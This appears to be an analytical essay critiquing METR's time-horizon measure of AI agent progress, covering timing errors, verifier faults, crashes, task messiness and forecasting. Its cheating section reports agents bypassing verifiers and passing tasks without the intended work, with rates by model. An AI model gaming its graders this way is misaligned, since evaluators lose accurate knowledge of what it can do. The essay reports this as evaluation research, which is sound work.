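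Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on task families they had left out of the fit. Both models predicted the results better than the shared-slope straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For some of these AIs, the new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the three curves nearly coincide. The flat stretch therefore changes estimates of how fast horizons grew a few years ago much more than it changes the estimated horizons of recent agents.

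Nobody has established why the stretch is flat. Errors in human times obscure the relationship between time and difficulty, but Barry saw no clear sign that these errors were larger at some task lengths than at others, so they don't readily explain why one stretch is flatter than the rest. Something other than human time may determine which of these tasks are hard for an AI.

### Five questions about validity

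Nguyen and Fithian list five questions for anyone who wants to express AI capability in human time or a similar unit:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that solving them shows the capability we care about?
2. Is it enough to give each AI one ability and each task one difficulty?
3. Does human time have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks, and have people measured it well?
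4. Does human time predict which tasks AIs pass?
5. Does an equal increase in human time mean an equal increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, which is a lot to assume, and offer two plots for checking the last two.

One of these, the time-to-difficulty conversion plot, shows each task as a point, with human time along the bottom and estimated difficulty up the side. A spline runs through the points, and the band around it shows how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian add a reference line whose slope corresponds to human time explaining half the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well where the spline is at least as steep as that line. On METR's suite, the spline is generally that steep, except between 2 and 30 minutes.

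The conditional success plot instead has one curve for each of seven human completion times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Each curve shows how likely each AI is to pass a task of that length, with the AIs in order of release. Wide gaps between the curves mean that human time helps predict whether an AI will pass. The curves for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at tasks of any length than an AI with a 4-minute horizon.

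These corrections change METR's chart less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates instead of horizons, using the zero point and unit that best matched METR's scale, and the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their improved horizons matched METR's less closely. An AI's estimated ability depends on its results across all 228 tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it.

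METR's chart thus seems to be a good summary of how AIs perform on the suite as a whole, but its labels in minutes seem misleading over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if *f* really isn't straight, we shouldn't call the plotted quantity a time horizon, though it may still be a useful measure of ability. The close match between the two sets of estimates is not independent support for the suite. Both sets come from the same test results, so if the tasks were unrepresentative, both would be wrong in the same way.

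### How well METR knows the human times

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without the context a programmer ordinarily has at work, such as knowledge of the code, earlier conversations and what has already been tried. METR says its figures therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of work by someone who knows the project.

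Counting only successful attempts also makes some tasks look shorter than they are. If four people try a task and two give up after ten hours, the human time comes from the two who finished. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100 hours. If both get a measured time, those times will be about the same, because few people would keep working for 50 or 100 hours.

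Kwa defends ignoring failed attempts by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If so, treating every failure as proof that the task takes longer would make the times too long. That is a fair reason not to count every failure, but ignoring all of them is also extreme.

For 29% of the tasks (about 66), METR had no usable measurement of human completion time and relied on an expert's estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, notes that long tasks have such estimates more often than short ones. The estimates can be badly wrong. One task contributor found that METR's data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

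Barry estimated the typical size of these errors by comparing successful attempts at the same task, and by comparing experts' earlier estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of individual attempt times fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. His model implies that the geometric mean of four independent successful attempts would be closer, falling within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length 80% of the time.

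Errors in METR's time estimates can bias the horizon even if they are equally likely in either direction. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam include many who were lucky that day. A strong agent that passes these tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it has completed.

Barry tried two corrections. First, he capped every task at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Second, he added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky, though, because adding the same amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

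### What timing errors do to the trend

METR calculates the intervals around its time horizons as if the human completion times were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, included the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. It also found that if all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

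| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Taking account of failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Capping all tasks at eight hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Removing random timing errors by extrapolation | Down roughly 25–40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Reasonable alternative curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
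| Systematic error as large as the spread between testers | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

Some corrections raise the horizon and others lower it, so simply adding them up does not give the true horizon. If the reported horizon is ten hours, the true one could easily be five or twenty.

The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the number of months between doublings stays the same.

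An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and the change is larger over a narrower range of horizons. Suppose measured horizons grow from 1 minute to 12 hours, about 9.5 doublings, but METR's times for the longest tasks are too high by a factor of 2.3. The true final horizon is then 5.2 hours, so there were 8.3 doublings and the true doubling time is 14% longer than the reported one. If we measure only the growth from 1 hour to 12 hours, the same error reduces 3.6 doublings to 2.4, and the true doubling time is 50% longer.

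The long-run trend is much better supported than any recent change in it. Kwa supports the long-run trend by pointing out that METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. Kwa also relays a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and growth would be faster than it looks.

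### Where human time predicts poorly

All of this concerns software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where human completion time predicts AI success fairly well overall. In other fields, this relationship can fail in two ways that have quite different consequences.

An AI may be much worse in one field than in another. METR's follow-up study by Kwa and Cheng (2025) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Human time may still rank tasks correctly within each field, but a one-hour horizon in software doesn't imply a one-hour horizon in other fields.

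Human time fails more seriously as a measure of difficulty when longer tasks in a field aren't reliably harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that Kwa and Cheng ran into this with questions about videos, where the correlation between human time and AI success was low. They add that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A curve fitted to such tasks can still cross 50% success, but the crossing point is a poor guide to which tasks an AI can do.

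Document processing may be another such field, since scores there barely fell as human completion time rose in the reliability study by Khanal, Tao and Zhou. One likely explanation is that people take a long time to read long documents and models don't. The study's human times were estimates, so errors in them could also have hidden a real relationship.

Price has predicted AI success no better than human time has. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often models completed it. Kwa had expected pay to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours and does not know why it wasn't. This is a problem for METR because the result comes from software, the field where human time is supposed to work best. But a client's price also reflects urgency, bargaining and guesswork, so the result is weaker evidence than measured times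 would be.

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but that agreement may not make up for the weaknesses of any one suite. A comment published by the newsletter Transformer objects that many of the human times in that comparison were annotators' guesses, so the benchmarks could share the same errors. *WeirdML Time Horizons* has language models predict how long a human researcher would need for unusual machine-learning problems. On that scale GPT-4 has a horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval from 4 to 51, compared with about 4 minutes on METR's suite. Both the tasks and the timing method differ, so we can't tell which accounts for the sixfold gap.

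### Adding much longer tasks

By early 2026, METR's suite had too few hard tasks left to measure the best agents precisely. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. To address this, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses tasks that would take people far longer. It also includes appendices on difficulty estimation and time horizon diagnostics. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on the updated plot.

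Estimates are hard to avoid at these lengths. Four attempts at a single 200-hour task would take 800 hours, almost a third of the human time that Kwa and colleagues collected for their original study, and some of the attempts would fail. Estimates for such tasks may well be off by more than Barry's factor of four, which comes from tasks short enough for somebody to have finished.

The relationship between time and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data stop at 30 hours, see no reason to assume that the roughly straight line continues. It could turn steep if very long projects require something that one-day tasks don't. It could also flatten again, as it would if the longer tasks were padded. An agent with a one-day horizon could then reach a one-week horizon after only a slight improvement.

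A straight-line fit could not reveal such a flat stretch, because a straight line has the same slope throughout. The conversion plot could reveal one if there are enough new tasks and agents pass some and fail others. That plot is a better first check than the headline trend for whether a horizon of several days reflects more capability than a horizon of one day.

The existing data aren't enough to determine how the trend will continue. Moss fitted four plausible models of progress to METR's enlarged suite. All four fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

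### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

Even if METR knew every human time exactly and the conversion curve were perfectly straight, the chart might not show how fast AI is improving. To claim that AI improved twice as much this year as last, we need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of capability. Probably no measure of AI has such units.

Equal gains in percentage scores don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability, since going from 90% to 95% on a test may take far more improvement than going from 50% to 55%, or far less. Item-response theory doesn't solve this problem, because the distance between two AIs on its scale depends on the S-shaped curve that the statistician assumes between ability and success. A different curve might fit the results about as well and keep the AIs in mostly the same order, but change the size of the gaps between them.

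Human completion time doesn't settle how to measure capability gains either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 720. If hours measured capability, AI would have progressed more in those months than in its entire prior history. But the same step is only 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.3 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The data don't establish whether to count hours, doublings or some other function of the time horizon.

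Nguyen and Fithian found evidence for this objection. Their ability estimates closely match the logarithm of METR's horizons, so the same test results can be described as exponential growth in horizons or linear growth in ability. Someone who finds the first description alarming and the second reassuring is reacting to the choice of axis.

Kwa, presenting METR's defence in the January note, describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark scores into an intuitive comparison with people, and considers the long-run slope more important than any single model's value. This defence doesn't require the horizon to measure capability in equal units. Unlike a unit of Rasch ability, an hour of human work means something outside the benchmark. Kwa also rejects the idea that doubling the horizon doubles automation. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure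 may then take a person longer to fix.

I think this answers the objection for some uses of the horizon and not for others.

A company or regulator may want to know whether an agent can do tasks that take a skilled newcomer a week. Answering that requires accurate human completion times near one week and test tasks similar to the ones that matter for the decision. It doesn't require equal increases in human time to match equal increases in difficulty.

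Forecasts are affected much more, because extrapolating the trend requires an assumption about how hard each further doubling will be. One well-known forecasting model, from the AI Futures project, has a parameter for this difficulty. According to Kwa, changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating its value.

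## What besides capability moves scores on long tasks?

Even if a benchmark had no padding and its makers knew exactly how long each task takes a person, its scores could still rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. An agent may run out of time, its computer may crash, or the verifier may reject correct work. The agent may also cheat, or its developer may have trained it on very similar tasks. Most of these problems have little effect on the result of a ten-minute task but can largely determine the result of a ten-hour one.

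### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over such faults concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a stack of N disks sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same simple rule produces every move, however many disks there are.

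The dispute began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). The models had to list every move without running any code, and one illegal move failed the attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm made no difference. The researchers concluded that these models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

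Some of that collapse comes from plotting results against the number of disks, which makes the ordinary compounding of errors look like a sudden drop. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of making no mistake. If a model solves six disks 90% of the time, then at the same error rate per move it would solve seven disks 81% of the time, eight 65%, nine 43%, ten 18% and eleven 3%.

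Lawsen (2025) raised two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, Apple's team gave models zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and the unsolvable cases had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Second, some answers are too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves for 13 disks exceeds 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the written list would have needed about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

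The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. They pointed out that models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about output limits is weaker, because the move list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short. But a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas the revised paper reports that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within about 100 moves with ten.

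A constant error rate can't fully explain the results either. It would put the first mistake at about the same move with ten disks as with 12, but models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also collapsed at eight disks even when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words.

Later experiments supported parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the new position after each batch. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with a much shorter puzzle, five pairs and a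 boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a fresh call to a model for every move and showed it only what it needed for that step. It repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a single call is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes, the vote is right with probability

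1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If a single vote picks the right move 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes for each move would give a 34% chance of completing all million moves, and requiring a lead of four would give a 99% chance. The models were relatively small and don't reason at length, but a different harness was enough to take them from a few hundred moves to a million.

Voting works here because no single move in the Tower of Hanoi is hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 disks (4,095 moves). In the same paper, o4-mini also played Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. That puzzle takes only 168 moves with 12 pieces a side, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix a mistake that most of the votes share. The hard moves also differed from model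 to model, so they don't seem to be a fixed feature of the puzzle.

Letting a model run code can make an even larger difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved 1% of the deepest circuit problems without tools and 88% with code execution. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 29.6% to 91.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 on a state-tracking task drawn from software work.

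Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The ban is reasonable for a test of unaided reasoning, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to what an agent with a computer can do. The ban lowers the score more with each added disk, while the program that solves the puzzle stays the same length.

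### Time limits and full context windows

Limits on time or text lower scores mainly on long tasks, because an agent that finishes early doesn't reach them. *SWE-Marathon* gives agents 2 to 10 hours for projects that it estimates would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and it doesn't tell them the limit. In a sample of 526 failures attributed to the agent, 165 (31%) were timeouts. Wasted effort probably caused some of these, since the harness with 63 of the 83 audited timeouts also had the highest share of repeated commands (32%).

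Long runs can also fill a model's context window, which forces the harness to replace the history with a summary. In *SWE-Marathon*, none of the 71 runs with such a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of comparable runs without one. This is unlikely to be chance, since 71 independent runs with an 8.9% success rate would all fail only about one time in 750.

But the result doesn't show that summarising caused the failures. A history gets that long mostly when the task is hard or the agent is stuck, so many of the 71 runs may have been failing already. The context windows also ranged from 197,000 tokens to a million, so some models needed summaries much sooner than others. Peng and colleagues make the general point that a summary may only be a sign that a run is already going badly. An evaluator could test whether summarising causes failures by copying runs shortly before the window fills, then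 continuing one copy with its full history and the other with a summary.

Khanal and colleagues varied the harness by running their reliability tests with and without an added memory. For each of the ten models, the memory either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or made no difference. They tested only one simple memory design, but the result shows that a feature meant to help with long tasks can lower the score.

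### Crashes

If a test machine has a 1% chance of crashing in any hour, crashes will ruin about one in 600 ten-minute runs, 10% of ten-hour runs and 33% of forty-hour runs. A benchmark that counts crashes as failures will show success rates falling as tasks get longer, even for an agent that never makes a mistake.

Crashes are common enough to matter. Of the 746 failed runs that *SWE-Marathon* examined, 141 (19%) had crashed before the agent took its first turn. *SWE-Marathon* excluded these from its analysis of why agents fail. Crashes this early can't have resulted from the length of the run, and the paper gives no rate for later ones. To measure that rate, evaluators would have to log the cause and time of each crash and repeat the affected runs.

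### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Suppose it rejects a share *f* of correct solutions and accepts a share *g* of incorrect ones. Then

reported success = true success × (1 − f) + (1 − true success) × g

The table shows the result if both error rates are 5%.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
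| 90% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

An imperfect verifier lowers scores on easy tasks and raises them on hard ones. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so even a small rate of false passes can account for most of the apparent successes at the longest lengths.

Correct work is probably also rejected more often on longer tasks, since a bigger project needs more checks. In one *SWE-Marathon* task, the agent builds a programming tool for Java, and 68,186 tests compare it with an existing one. If the agent must pass every test, a few faulty tests could make such a task impossible to pass.

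Error rates depend heavily on where the checks come from. Peng and colleagues cite an audit from *DeepSWE* (2026), by Wenqi Huang, Charley Lee, Leonard Tng and Serena Ge, in which a judge reviewed runs that a verifier had already graded. The two disagreed on 1.4% of runs when people had written the checks for the task, but on 32.4% when the benchmark had taken its tests from pull requests (code changes submitted to a project). Some of the errors may be the judge's, and the disagreement rates don't show whether the verifiers were mostly too strict or too lenient.

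A separate audit suggests that inherited tests are the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced coding tasks that may take a professional hours to days, and described them all as human-verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%).

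The audit found four main faults, three of which lower scores. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions never mention, some instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce, and other instructions mislead the agent. The fourth fault, tests that check too little of the requested feature, raises scores. OpenAI explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to recognise every valid solution.

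Pass rates on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, an agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and so could models having seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, on an older benchmark, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass tests with unstated requirements.

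### Why a few broken tasks hide high reliability

A few broken tasks make little difference to a 50% horizon. If 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible, an agent that would otherwise pass half of them passes 49%. But a perfect agent would pass only 98%, even on the shortest tasks, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR gives this example in its January note and concludes that measuring a 99% horizon would require the share of broken or mislabelled tasks to be far below 1%.

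Some tasks in existing benchmarks fail validation. *MemTrace* (2026) left out two of the 48 tasks in SWE-EVO, a benchmark of large software updates, because they failed the benchmark's own validation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines. These checks remove tasks that visibly don't work, but they may miss a test that runs properly and requires the wrong behavior.

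A benchmark may also have too few tasks to measure high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite has fewer than 300. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tasks in a row only 5% of the time, so a perfect record on that many would be good evidence of 99% reliability. The same agent would pass 30 in a row 74% of the time, and an agent that fails 5% of the time would do so 21% of the time, so 30 tasks are too few to distinguish the two with any confidence.

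Long tasks are also harder to check. People have completed few of the longest ones, so evaluators often have no human solution to prove that a task is possible. *SWE-Marathon* requires a human-written solution that passes the verifier, and its reviewers read the logs of pilot runs to look for faults. These checks are a good safeguard, but they take so much work that the benchmark has only 20 tasks.

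### Cheating

An agent cheats when it passes a task without doing the intended work. It might exploit a weakness in the verifier or find an answer it wasn't supposed to see. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the evaluator didn't intend it to use and that would be unavailable in the real situation.

Undetected cheating raises scores. Like false passes, it matters more on long tasks, because when honest success is rare, a few successful cheats can make up much of the score. A long run also gives an agent more time to look for a shortcut.

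Evaluators now routinely find cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every capability evaluation run by AISI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If an agent appears to pass half of such tasks and 16% of its passes are cheats, its honest pass rate is 42%. With a slope of 1, counting those cheats as failures would shorten its 50% horizon by just over a quarter.

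Some models cheat much more often than others. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a clear bypass of the verifier in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The harness seems to matter too. Cheating was involved in 57% of GPT-5.5's analysed failures in one harness and 24% in another.

Such large differences in cheating rates can distort a ranking. Suppose two agents can each honestly pass 2% of a set of long tasks. One cheats in a quarter of the runs it would otherwise fail, and the other cheats in 1% of them. The verifier misses a tenth of the cheating by each agent. The first agent would score about 4.5% and the second 2.1%, so the first would look more than twice as capable.

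A well-protected verifier can prevent cheating from raising scores. *SWE-Marathon* used AI agents to search for exploits before it accepted a task, restricted what agents could reach during runs, and audited the runs afterwards. Agents tried some form of cheating in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, and submitted work that contained a clear bypass in 10.2%. None of the cheating the audit identified earned a pass.

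The audit can't rule out cheating that left no trace, so the true rates may be higher. Cheating that the verifier catches can lower an agent's score, because the agent might have passed some of those tasks honestly. The score then reflects its willingness to cheat as well as its skill. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do could explicitly forbid the shortcut and repeat the run.

### Training on similar tasks

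Developers can raise a score without the agent cheating by training it on the kinds of task in the benchmark. METR's January note explains that this is hard to avoid because any task a computer can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and developers train their models extensively on such exercises. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark maker would need tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training.

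Critics of METR's chart argue that it was especially exposed to this in 2025. Leading models then had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published short descriptions of the tasks in its pool, and many of those in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. Developers were openly trying to improve their models at both. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on a few types of task, perhaps without thinking of METR.

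With so few tasks, small gains have a large effect on an agent's horizon. If the horizon depended on those 14 alone, passing eight instead of seven would lengthen it by a third, assuming a slope of 1. This problem affects long tasks more than short ones because long tasks are expensive to make, so a suite usually has fewer of them and they cover fewer kinds of work.

Defenders of the chart reply that the trend doesn't depend on those 14 tasks. It covers six years, and researchers have found similar exponential growth in other datasets. METR has also enlarged its suite since then. These are good arguments against the charge that the trend is an accident of a few tasks, but they are less convincing against the charge of targeted training. Many of the other datasets also consist of tasks a computer can grade, so developers could have been training for all of them at once.

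There is no evidence that any developer trained specifically to improve its position on METR's chart. Training on similar tasks usually gives a model a real skill. A model that has practised thousands of cybersecurity contests is probably better at them, but it hasn't necessarily improved as much at other kinds of long projects. Training on the benchmark's own problems is worse, because the model may remember the answers. That was OpenAI's main reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation after finding broken tasks in it.

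Private tasks can partly test whether memorised answers are raising scores. *SWE-Bench Pro* has public tasks from 11 code repositories, hidden ones from another 12, and a third set from the private code of 18 startups. If a new model improved much more on the public tasks than on the others, it had probably seen the public ones or close copies of them. Equal improvement on all three would make memorised answers unlikely, but the gains could still come from practice on the same type of coding problem. To test for that, evaluators would need long tasks of a kind developers haven't been training for.

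## Which parts of real projects do long benchmarks leave out?

Developers train models on work that a computer can grade, and benchmarks mostly test them on the same kind of work. To write a verifier, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as success and express it in code. This rules out jobs that consist mostly of deciding what success means, and jobs whose results take months to appear.

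The tasks that remain also tend to give an agent fast feedback. In munge_data, the agent can run its script on the example files and immediately see whether the output is right. In a company, the person given this job might first have to notice that the example files are out of date, agree on a format with the team that will receive the data, and ask whether the conversion is worth doing. A benchmark maker could lengthen the task to about a working week for a person by asking for forty conversions instead of one, but the agent would still have its example files and no one to consult.

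Adding more hours of the same kind of work to a task doesn't fix construct underrepresentation. It may even hide the problem, because people tend to assume that a week-long task contains whatever makes a week of real work difficult.

### METR's messiness scores

METR tried to measure how far its own tasks are from real work. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences:

- A program scores every task.
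- No task involves other autonomous agents, whether as partners or as rivals.
- Few tasks require the agent to economise on a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made it more expensive to collect human times.
- The environment mostly stays as it is until the agent acts.

METR turned these and other differences into 16 "messiness" factors. The others include whether the situation is novel and whether the task comes from a real-world setting. Each task of a minute or longer got one point for every factor present. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

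To separate messiness from length, the researchers predicted each task's success rate from how long it takes humans, then checked whether messiness explained the prediction errors. On HCAST, the largest of the three task sets in the original suite, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

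The agents' failures fit this result. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function and had to use probes sparingly. In another task, the instructions mentioned a file documenting a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the interface and opened the file only after an error. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so newer agents may behave differently.

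However, success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is METR's main evidence that its trend applies beyond tidy problems. It's useful, but it covers a narrow range. Every task was automatically scored and none involved other agents, so the comparison can't show how progress differs on tasks that lack automatic scoring or involve other agents. We also can't extend the result to much messier work. If each extra point of messiness lowered success by 8 percentage points across the whole scale, a research paper would have a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower than an average METR task of the same length, and a straight line fitted to messiness scores below 8 can't support that prediction.

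### Objections to the level of the horizon

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's chart "cannot be saved". METR did not comment on the essay before publication, but Kwa and colleagues had already discussed several of its points in their paper. Some of the objections would change the horizon length METR should report for a given agent, while others would change the estimated growth rate of horizons, which matters more for forecasts.

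Witkin's first objection is that the headline result should have been how models did on the messiest half of the tasks, since METR itself says that messier tasks are more like real work. No model passed more than 30% of that half. This figure is out of date, because the newest models in the comparison are from the first half of 2025. But the objection is still sound about the level of performance, since a horizon measured on an average METR task will overstate what the same agent can do on a messier one.

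The second objection is that the human times are too long. METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and obtained about three successful times per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and Witkin argues that people paid by the hour have a reason to work slowly. The bonuses weaken this argument, because the fastest tester on each task received an extra payment equal to the hourly pay for an attempt of average length. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, which was to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks with better expected earnings.

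METR ran a small experiment that provides better evidence that the times are long. It compared how long its own maintainers and outside contractors took on real issues from one of its code repositories. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also attempted the issues. Maintainers scored the results by hand, from 0 for a change that needed fundamental rework to 1 for a change they could merge as it was.

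| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Best model's average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Comments across ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 |
| Reweighting in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, mostly unsuccessful | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated and that its charts therefore exaggerate what AI can replace. METR replies that its horizon describes the work of a skilled person new to the project. The table offers some support for that choice, because the contractors' times put the issues in the same order as the models' scores, while the maintainers took five minutes on issues where the best score ranged from 0.02 to 1. But four issues are too few to establish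 a pattern. For a manager deciding whether an agent can replace an experienced employee, the reported horizon is still probably several times too long.

This kind of error has a limited effect on forecasts if it applies equally to all tasks. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, which would put a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that by only 0.6 years. By the same arithmetic, dividing every horizon by 18 would add about two and a half years. Doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

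### Objections to the trend

Witkin anticipates this defence and replies that the error in the human times varies with task length. People with the right expertise couldn't do very short tasks much faster, but they might do long ones much faster. The range of human times would then be narrower, and horizons would have grown more slowly than METR reports.

The argument is valid, but METR's limited data point the other way. In the table, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers on the five-minute issues and about six times as long on the 20-minute one. Kwa and colleagues also reviewed recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting that overhead would shorten the short tasks most, which would widen the range of task lengths and make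 growth look faster. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also found the doubling time fairly stable, though it could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks.

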